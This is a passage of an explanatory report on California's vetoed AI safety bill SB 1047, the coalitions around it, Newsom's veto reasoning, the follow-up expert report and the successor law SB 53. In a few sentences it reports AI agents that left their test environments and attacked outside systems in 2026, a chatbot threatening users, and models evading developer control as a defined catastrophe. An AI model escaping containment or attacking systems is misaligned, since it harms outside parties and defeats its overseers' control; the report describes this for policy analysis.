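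Without the bill, that second tier has stayed close behind. Epoch AI measured a four-month gap in the first half of 2026, though individual models can appear further behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, only matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Howard already considered Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models better than Llama 3 in June 2024, a month before Meta released the largest version. Meta has since become less committed to open release, though no state law forced it to change. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

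The benefits of open weights are easy to document. Developers download them by the million, adapt them to their own languages and trades, and run them without sending private data to anyone. Outsiders could not have corrected the censored model in Howard's example if its weights had been closed.

The best documented harm from open models is on a smaller scale than the bill's critical harms. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using freely downloadable image generators to make sexual abuse images of children. Those models were far too small for SB 1047 to cover, and the bill did not address that kind of harm. The AI agents whose 2026 attacks on outside systems revived interest in the bill came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their leading models private.

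This record is less reassuring than it looks, because investigators may miss the part that open models play in an attack. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such logs for a model that a criminal runs on their own machine.

### What a Californian law could have changed

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on model developers and operators of large computing clusters. It would not have required websites to remove dangerous weights or forbidden Californians to download them. If a company in Hangzhou had published a model that a careful developer would not release, Californians could have downloaded it the same day. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention location, so the company might have been covered, but only if its model exceeded the bill's thresholds. Even then, the attorney general would have struggled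 to collect a penalty from a firm with no property in the United States.

Howard expected a restrictive law to push open development out of the state and make Americans rely on Chinese models. The best open models are now Chinese even though Newsom vetoed the bill, so other causes were enough to bring this about. The bill could have added to them by giving American companies one more reason to keep a $300 million model closed, while their Chinese competitors trained cheaper models that the bill did not cover.

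The bill would have improved safety mainly when an American company was the first to build a model with a new and dangerous ability and wanted to publish it. Chinese developers would probably have caught up within months, and California would have had no say in whether they published their models. Keeping the American model closed would therefore have delayed public access to the ability, which would have helped more against hacking than against a biological weapon.

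## Who supported the bill, who opposed it and why

Mozilla and the nonprofit EleutherAI sided with Meta and the state's main business lobby in the dispute over open models. The bill's supporters were also varied, including a Hollywood union, Elon Musk, and about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

### The supporters

SB 1047 had three sponsors, the term used in California for outside groups that propose and promote a bill, and they supported it for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research group, worried about catastrophe. Its lawyer Nathan Calvin warned that such threats "may materialize quickly", in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published after the veto. Economic Security California Action cared more about corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, said in a release from Wiener's office that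 it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable". Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, argued that young people would have to live with any damage the technology caused.

The best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make developers liable for a catastrophe regardless of fault. They compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and government had made safe through deliberate effort. They could not specify the nature or timing of the risks, but thought some might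 emerge "within years, rather than decades". They also expected it to become clearer within a year that rejecting the bill was a mistake, but the hacking incidents that revived interest in the bill came nearly two years later.

According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in September, signing a statement that called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, and the head of legal at Musk's company xAI. They were a tiny share of the companies' workforces, but they knew the work the bill would regulate, and some were contradicting their employers. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William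 Saunders, had a personal reason to want the bill's whistleblower protections, because OpenAI had told departing staff to give up the right to criticise the company or risk losing their shares.

Most of the other large organisations that backed the bill had little to do with catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, wrote to Newsom about deepfake pornography and the theft of its members' likenesses. SB 1047 addressed neither, but the union still called it "a measured first step", as The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The National Organization for Women argued that AI disasters would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, and its president described the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. SEIU, a service workers' union with nearly two million members, also supported the bill. Support from these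 groups gave the bill political weight, but it is not evidence that the safety rules would have worked.

Musk endorsed the bill in late August. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote, in a post quoted by KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). He said that for over 20 years he had wanted AI regulated like any technology that might endanger the public. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other.

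### The opponents

Meta's objections went beyond open models. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, while IBM opposed it outright. The Verge reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all raised the possibility that companies would leave the state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that threat "just theater".

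Venture investors focused on startups, while trade groups objected more broadly. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for 14 organisations on 6 September, complained that the bill regulated "the technology itself" over threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". It compared developers to engine makers held automatically liable for any dangerous car that someone later built. The comparison doesn't fit SB 1047, which did not impose liability without fault. The Chamber raised a stronger objection when it asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if a third party might later make it dangerous. It also complained that the bill left cheaper dangerous models "unchecked", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no danger was imminent.

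NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and other groups argued in a letter that no amendment could fix a bill that "regulates model development instead of misuse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work.

Opposition from his own party probably hurt Wiener most. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the intervention "a rare move". Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill separately. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted her calling it "more harmful than helpful" to California's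 effort to lead on AI while protecting consumers.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the fullest argument against the bill four days after the joint letter, when Wiener had already softened it. They wrote that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem and lacked the standards and tests that such a law would rely on. They preferred to prevent attacks with biological or chemical weapons through federal control of the physical tools needed to make them. They also wanted legislators to address existing misuse, such as scams and fake pornography, before speculative misuse.

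The objection about missing standards was strong, and the bill's defenders could answer only that a duty of reasonable care would adjust as tests improved. Controls on physical tools would help against a weapon that needs a laboratory, but not against a cyberattack. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that developers in other states could publish what California restricted, though this argument applied better to developers abroad.

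Both would have supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and they praised the new public reporting requirements. The largest companies also did little to fight the whistleblower rules. The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them, even in lengthy letters to legislators.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic first took a formal position on 23 July, when it offered to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it wanted. It proposed keeping what it called the "safety core". Companies would have to publish a safety framework and be truthful about whether they followed it, and they would have some incentive to make it effective. The state would not prescribe the framework's contents. If a weak framework materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else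 had initiated the catastrophe.

Anthropic based this proposal partly on its own experience. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months writing the company's framework, but using it for the first time in a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that a state agency writing detailed rules would probably get some wrong and might lock the industry into poor practices.

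Although companies know more than regulators about how their models behave, the threat of liability works only if a company can pay. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth, and any further damage would not increase the penalty. A company racing a competitor might also accept a small risk of ruin for a large chance of winning. The final bill dealt with these problems better than Anthropic's proposal would have, because it allowed court orders before any harm occurred and required yearly audits.

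By August, Anthropic judged that the bill had moved about halfway towards what it wanted. It wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. It had doubts about court orders and audits, and worried that people might abuse the whistleblower protections. It blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. Fortune reported that the company declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. This was consistent with its position in July, when it had promised support only in return for all of its amendments.

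In a letter of the same date opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) agreed with the aim of developing frontier models safely, but wrote that national security and competition with China required federal rules. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's defences. It wanted states to work on bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the data centres and power plants that AI needs. It also warned that engineers would leave California. It barely discussed the bill's thresholds or the standard of reasonable care.

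Anthropic agreed that these were, in theory, national security questions the federal government might handle best, but it differed with OpenAI about what to do if Congress failed to act. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted Congress would pass anything in that time. It suggested that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would have partly addressed OpenAI's concern about scarce expertise.

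Anthropic's forecast about Congress has proved more accurate than OpenAI's hopes for federal action. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of federal progress, but President Trump revoked it five months later. By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier models. OpenAI may have been right that such a law belonged at the federal level, but the practical choice in 2024 was between a state law and voluntary commitments.

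### What the polls measured

After the veto, Wiener's office said polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill. A California Chamber of Commerce poll showed the opposite. Most of the polls came from organisations with a stake in the result.

| Who paid for the poll | Who answered | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation (25–26 August 2024) | Californians; margin of error 4.2 points | Safety tests for advanced AI, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer had not taken appropriate precautions | 70% | 13% |
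| Center for AI Safety, through David Binder Research | Californians | A requirement that companies test AI models for safety risks | 77% | – |
| Economic Security Project, through YouGov | Registered voters across the country | SB 1047 | 78% | – |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | A new state agency, fines for small startups that disobeyed it, and companies possibly leaving the state | 28% | 46% |

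The AI Policy Institute had also found 59% support in July and 65% in early August. Support minus opposition was plus 57 points in its last poll and minus 18 in the Chamber's, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. The pollsters described the bill differently to respondents, most of whom had probably never heard of SB 1047.

In its question, the Chamber told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out state bureaucrats' orders. This was misleading because nearly all startups were exempt from the bill's main duties. The question also included the argument that companies would leave, but no argument on the other side.

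The AI Policy Institute's description of the bill was accurate but incomplete. It mentioned tests and precautions, which sound sensible to almost anyone, but left out audits, costs and the possible effect on open models, so respondents who approved of safety tests had not necessarily weighed them against anything. The results are good evidence that Californians wanted companies to test powerful AI, but much weaker evidence that they had a view on this bill.

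### What divided the coalitions

Supporters often attributed the opposition to financial interests. This explanation fits Google, Meta and OpenAI well, since they would have had to comply, and also investors who expected their companies to grow. Transformer found that every major AI company either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. But those companies included Anthropic, and Transformer warned that members do not always share a trade group's views.

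Musk's support is harder to explain by commercial interest, because xAI was about to train a model above the bill's limits. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed the burden the bill would place on it, but xAI, a younger and smaller company, would have had the same duties. Several startups, including Imbue, Magic and Notion, also supported the bill, even as Y Combinator warned that it would ruin companies like them. Startups could have had commercial reasons to support the bill or to oppose it.

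Local economic interest does not explain the politicians' positions. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, which might explain their opposition, but Wiener, the bill's author, represented San Francisco, where 21 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based by the California Chamber of Commerce's count. Some people suspected that Pelosi opposed the bill because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections", and her stated reasons do not contradict this.

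Beliefs about how soon AI might become dangerous better explain the scientists' positions. Hinton and Bengio, who supported the bill, thought disaster might be only years away. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, thought such fears were badly premature and opposed it. But the scientists' beliefs are hard to separate from their interests, because LeCun worked for Meta, while Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

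For companies, beliefs about danger were a much weaker guide to their position on the bill. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's lobbying arm later sponsored SB 1047, but both companies opposed it. Anthropic expected danger within a few years but still hesitated to support the bill, because rapid progress made rules more urgent and also more likely to be wrong. SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, although its members' complaints were not mainly about such dangers.

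Views on regulating a technology in advance explain why the trade groups opposed the bill. They objected to any rules on development and wanted the law to punish misuse. These views do not explain the opposition of OpenAI, which asked for federal regulation of frontier models, unless its request was only a way of delaying any regulation, and its letter does not settle whether it was. They also do not explain why several technology enthusiasts favoured the bill. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, praised it after publishing a long essay in defence of technological optimism. His optimism was conditional on people speeding up defensive technologies more than dangerous ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the bill's most persistent defenders, wanted the law to deal with dangerous models so that it could leave ordinary uses of AI alone.

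The bill's opponents did not agree on an alternative. Andrew Ng and many of the trade groups wanted the state to regulate harmful applications. Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047 since the week it was introduced, feared that regulating applications would be worse, because businesses would have to document every use of AI to comply with a growing list of rules. Mowshowitz shared that fear. A dynamist could therefore reasonably prefer a narrow rule for a few developers to broad rules for everyone who used their products.

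Much of the remaining disagreement depended on whom people trusted to act later. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal interference, so they had no general objection to the state going first. On AI, they trusted Congress to develop a better answer. Bengio and colleagues also preferred a federal law, but they described Congress as gridlocked and did not think companies would police themselves. People who agreed about the danger and the ideal law could therefore still disagree about SB 1047 if only some of them expected a later chance to legislate.

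### How the sides had changed by 2026

The coalition against state regulation loosened once liability was no longer at issue. By the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic supported it outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had said they would drop their opposition in return for amendments. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed.

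The argument also moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up a separate fund for Californian state races. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 in 2024, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

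Wiener entered the race for Pelosi's seat in October 2025, shortly before she announced her retirement. By September 2026, in the last weeks of the campaign, he was saying that California should have kept his original bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

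## The governor's veto and its reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 because he objected to its design, not to the idea behind it. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face severe consequences, and he thought the state might have to act if Congress did not.

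### The argument in the message

Step by step, Newsom's reasoning was:

1. SB 1047 regulates only the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be equally dangerous, or more so.
3. The bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
4. The bill ignores whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.
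5. It therefore applies strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.
6. It may also hold back innovation that serves the public.
7. AI rules should follow evidence about how the technology is developing, and keep pace with it.
8. SB 1047 does not rest on such evidence.

Conclusion: the governor should not sign the bill.

Even if all eight premises are true, they show only that a better bill was possible. Newsom also needed to show that California would be better off with no frontier AI law for a while than with SB 1047, and he did not argue for that. His promise to work with the legislature on another bill helps his case only if the wait was going to be short or safe. Michael Cohen, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line reply to the veto, pointed out that the state could have regulated the biggest models first and covered others later.

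### Small models and false security

The bill's main duties applied only to the largest models. Newsom's warning about smaller ones has proved fairly accurate, at least on general tests of ability. The fixed $100 million limit would have kept cheap but capable models exempt.

Newsom's inference that the bill could create a false sense of security is weaker. He gave no evidence about what the public would believe. His objection holds only if people would mistake a law about the largest models for control over AI in general, and if their complacency would do more harm than the law prevented. Legislatures often regulate only part of a danger. California sets stricter requirements for lorry drivers than for car drivers, and that doesn't lead people to think cars are harmless. Newsom had just signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe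 and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024). Most of them dealt with a single problem, such as sexual deepfakes or undisclosed training data.

The worry is more convincing if it is about legislators. After a long fight over one AI safety law, they might have been slow to pass another, even as the danger spread to models the first law missed.

Mowshowitz did not believe that narrow coverage was Newsom's real reason. Weeks earlier the governor had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", and covering small developers too would have made that effect worse. Newsom's later decisions partly support the critics, since SB 53 also reserved its strictest duties for the largest developers. He could answer that people would expect less protection from a law that mainly requires disclosure, so it would mislead them less. His administration did not propose baseline standards for all AI companies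 until November 2026, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Newsom predicted that the bill would harm innovation but did not explain how. Mowshowitz looked for signs of this harm in share prices on 17 September, when the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, and on 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. He found no large movement on either day, even for the chipmaker Nvidia, which would suffer from any general slowdown in AI. A possible disruption to the supply of quartz for chipmaking makes the second date harder to interpret, and share prices do not measure effects on startups that are not publicly traded. Still, investors in the big companies do not seem to have expected the bill to matter much.

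### Whether it matters where a model is used

Newsom was right that, for many harms, where a model is used matters more than its size. Reporters quoted by Mowshowitz gave examples of small models that help run electrical grids or handle medical records, and large ones that answer customers' questions. A mistake that would only annoy a shopper could kill a patient, so a sensible law about such mistakes would regulate a hospital's system more strictly than a shop's.

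SB 1047 addressed other harms. An attacker would ignore rules about high-risk settings, which is also the weakness of Howard's proposal to regulate only deployment. A law that applied only to deployment would also not cover harms that can begin before a model is deployed. A thief can steal the model's weights from the developer, and Kuang reported that in 2026 AI agents left their test environments and attacked outside systems.

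The setting still makes some difference to these dangers. A model with internet access and a company's passwords can do things that the same model cannot do on an isolated computer. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, opposed rules on models partly because, he argued, "safety is not a model property", a phrase Mowshowitz quoted to dispute it. Lee's point supports testing a model together with the tools it will have, which SB 1047 required to some extent. But it is a poor reason to leave the developer out of the rules, because the developer controls the setting until release.

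Newsom's complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions was mostly wrong. A developer's duties would have applied however customers used its model, but they would not have multiplied with each new use. As Mowshowitz put it, the bill addressed whether a model was safe to release, not what people did with it afterwards.

Newsom criticized the bill for covering too few models and too many uses, which suggests a law that applies to models of any size, but only in risky settings. Such a law would serve a different purpose, because it would mainly regulate hospitals, banks and small software companies. It would also have surprised some people who welcomed the veto, such as Nancy Pelosi, who thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", groups the law could reach. Samuel Hammond, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, predicted that the bill's opponents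 would regret turning down the narrow approach. Dean Ball's fear of rules about use already had a basis in California, where an earlier order from Newsom required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Newsom wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not say what such an analysis should contain or which findings would justify a law.

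Newsom cannot have been asking for proof that AI had already caused a catastrophe, since he refused to wait for one. If he wanted signs that models were gaining dangerous abilities, the developers' own tests could provide them. If he wanted proof that the bill's precautions would work, hardly any existed in 2024, and an alternative bill would have had the same problem. In a reply published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, but he supported this by citing the experts who had helped to write it, not findings.

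People who wanted stronger evidence had a reasonable case, because a rule written too early may require work that makes nobody safer and may be hard to undo. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of their case before arguing against it. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted new rules only once researchers understood what AI added to the risks of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics, including Fei-Fei Li, asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

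In the months after the veto, reasoning models, which use extra computing at run time, improved rapidly. SB 1047's thresholds did not count that computing. A legislature that waited until 2025 knew about this limitation, which the bill's drafters had barely had time to consider in 2024.

Casper and colleagues reply that the case for waiting depends on the kind of rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to document tests and report incidents. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because the reports reduce the uncertainty. Companies seldom volunteer embarrassing information. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account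 of its causes.

By this test, a lack of evidence was a poor reason to veto the whole bill. Most of SB 1047 was process regulation, including the published protocol, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The main substantive rule was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom's objection would have justified removing or softening that ban. But he could not amend the bill, and Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to change it.

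A simple calculation shows why people disagreed about the cost of delay:

cost of waiting = years of delay × yearly chance of a disaster × share of that chance the law would remove × size of the loss

Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would cost $10 billion, has a 1% chance of happening each year, and would be a fifth less likely under the law. A year's delay then adds an average of $20 million in damage. If it also saves five developers $6 million each in compliance spending, or $30 million in total, waiting looks slightly better. If the yearly chance is 5%, the added damage averages $100 million and waiting looks much worse. Nobody can settle which probability is closer to the truth. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of waiting for a better-designed law and the loss of what the state would have learned from a year of reports.

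The veto delayed California's first frontier AI duties by about a year, until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the stricter ones for longer. xAI released Grok 3 during that year, and California had no power to demand a safety protocol for it.

### Political explanations of the decision

Newsom was open about the pressure on him. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, he said such bills can depend on "who the last person on the call was". More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers had signed a letter asking him to approve the bill. The Chamber of Progress had released an AI-generated rock song urging him to "veto the chains that hold us down".

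Several of the bill's supporters attributed the veto at least partly to industry influence. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. Mowshowitz listed lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions among the likely causes, alongside a sincere worry about innovation. These opinions, from people who had just lost, show that lobbying took place, which nobody denies, but not that it decided the outcome. Ball thought Newsom meant at least some of what he wrote.

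Public opinion appeared to favour signing the bill. The AI Policy Institute had worked with Ball on a more neutral poll question, which presented both sides' arguments in random order, and found 62% in favour and 25% against. This is better evidence than either side's own polls.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate had passed the final bill with more than two-thirds, but only 48 of the Assembly's 80 members had voted for it, and an override needed 54.

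### What the governor set up instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state design "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Mowshowitz saw the choice of Li, who had opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company, as a sign that investors had got their way. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 academics who had written an article calling for a high standard of evidence, including Li, had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses in it.

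The group's conclusions were less favourable to the industry than this background might suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill but recommended that the state require companies to publish information and let outsiders check it. The group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and published the final version on 17 June.

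The group had no experiments on AI regulation to draw on, so it combined recent findings about AI models with the history of other technologies. One case was the early internet. Researchers had described its security weaknesses well before 1988, when a student's runaway program infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weak design was too widespread to replace easily. The group also examined tobacco companies, which hid their own evidence that smoking was harmful, and oil companies. ExxonMobil's researchers had forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain.

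The cases are good evidence that companies may conceal what they know and that early mistakes can last, but weak evidence about how soon to regulate. The report adds shorter examples of rules that worked, such as seat belts and building codes, but none of a rule that came too early and did harm, so the comparison was likely to favour action. Some respondents also objected that AI companies disclose far more than tobacco companies did. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that the motives might differ and left open whether the companies would keep their promises.

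The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that the state should rely on developers' expertise, because they understand their own models best, but should not have to take their word. An index had scored 14 major developers an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

The group's main practical advice was:

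- **Disclosure.** Developers should reveal more about where they get their data, how they manage safety and security, and how they test models before release. Companies that host models should report how widely people use them, because the developer of an open-weight model often cannot know.
- **Outside testing.** Independent researchers need legal protection, since many companies' terms of service forbid safety research or threaten to ban the people who do it. The public should also learn how much time and access testers had, and whether the developer paid them.
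- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report certain harmful events, while users could report them voluntarily. The list of events should start short, so that trivial reports do not bury important ones, and grow as regulators learn.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law could protect employees who report dangers in good faith even if the company has broken no law, and the state should consider protecting contractors too.

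Much of this resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed. The incident system was weaker than SB 1047's in one respect. The group designed it mainly for events after deployment, so it would not clearly have covered an agent that escaped during a company's own tests.

### Which of the veto's objections the group upheld

The group agreed with Newsom most clearly about thresholds. It concluded that legislators should not set them by training compute alone, because training methods improve quickly and compute does not reflect how people use a model. It preferred thresholds that matched a law's purpose. A law against misuse, for example, would ideally cover models that tests had shown to have dangerous abilities. The group admitted that such tests were not yet reliable enough and that their results came too late for duties that begin before training.

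The group therefore accepted compute as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserved a closer look, which is roughly how SB 1047 had used it. The bill also fell short of the group's advice, because it would have let the state update the number of operations every year but not replace compute with a better measure. The group wanted regulators to be able to do both.

The group also supported Newsom's concern about smaller developers. It cited DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model, and it warned against limits based on a company's general size, such as its number of employees. It did not test his prediction of a false sense of security, but it did warn that people might treat a company's safety tests as a guarantee, and it proposed publishing how rigorous the tests were.

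Bommasani and colleagues agreed only in part with Newsom about where models are used. They pointed out that "a knife on a playground" is different from a knife elsewhere, and they suggested that a law could select models by their number of users. But they also wanted oversight of models inside the company, during testing and before release, as governments already require for dangerous biological research. That position contradicts the idea that regulation should begin with deployment.

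The group interpreted Newsom's demand for evidence much more broadly than the bill's opponents had. It counted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, noting that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. It also provided something like the trajectory analysis he had asked for. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to significantly helping with major cyberattacks. The group still called the evidence on these dangers inconclusive, and recommended judging models by the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. It treated the remaining uncertainty as a reason to require more information, much as Casper and colleagues had, and warned that the opportunity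 to set good rules might not last.

These findings show that enough evidence could be collected in nine months, largely from documents that companies had chosen to publish. The findings came after the veto, so they do not prove that Newsom had enough evidence in September 2024.

The report left out most of what had made SB 1047 controversial. It did not recommend a standard of care, penalties or a duty to be able to shut a model down. It noted that legislators might want different duties for people who modify a model, but it did not propose any. It treated the regulation of open-weight models, jobs and the environment as outside its scope. It gave legislators detailed advice on what developers should disclose, but very little on what should happen if a developer's disclosures were alarming. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that Wiener based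 his next bill on the report's advice.

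## SB 53: disclosure in place of liability

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Like SB 1047, it addresses catastrophic risks, but it requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety rules, and the state can fine a developer that breaks them. The law does not specify how careful developers must be or when a model is too dangerous to release.

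### Who is covered

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich company can't avoid being classed as large by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

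The Act has no threshold based on training cost. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will therefore come under its lighter duties, while the revenue threshold restricts the heavier ones to big companies. The hypothetical company that plans to spend $150 million on computing for a model in 2027 would have to publish a short description of each new model, report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it would not need a safety framework unless its revenue passed $500 million. The Act's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under the Act.

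SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original training run. This partly addresses the problem of reasoning models, though compute used at run time still doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would remain far below the limit. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It may suggest measures other than compute, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

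Under SB 53, a developer is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the Act's threshold, so someone who spends $42,000 removing the refusals from an open model does not qualify. The Act has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative" category, and it does not specify whether the original developer must report an incident that involves an altered copy.

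### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
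- carry out a cyberattack, or do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list is closed, with no counterpart to the clause on "other grave harms" that Anthropic had wanted to delete from SB 1047.

SB 53's most important omission is cyberattacks directed by people, some of which SB 1047 would have counted. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The ransomware gang that used a model to fix its code and cost hospitals $700 million would fall outside the Act on two grounds, because people ran the attack and the loss was under $1 billion. The July version also added up the damage from a whole scheme or course of conduct, but under the final text a hundred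 separate attacks costing $20 million each don't amount to a catastrophe.

Some changes widened the definition. The July version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the final version requires more than 50. SB 53 also excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't point to a cheap, exempt model that gives out the same information, as it arguably could have under SB 1047.

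### Critical safety incidents

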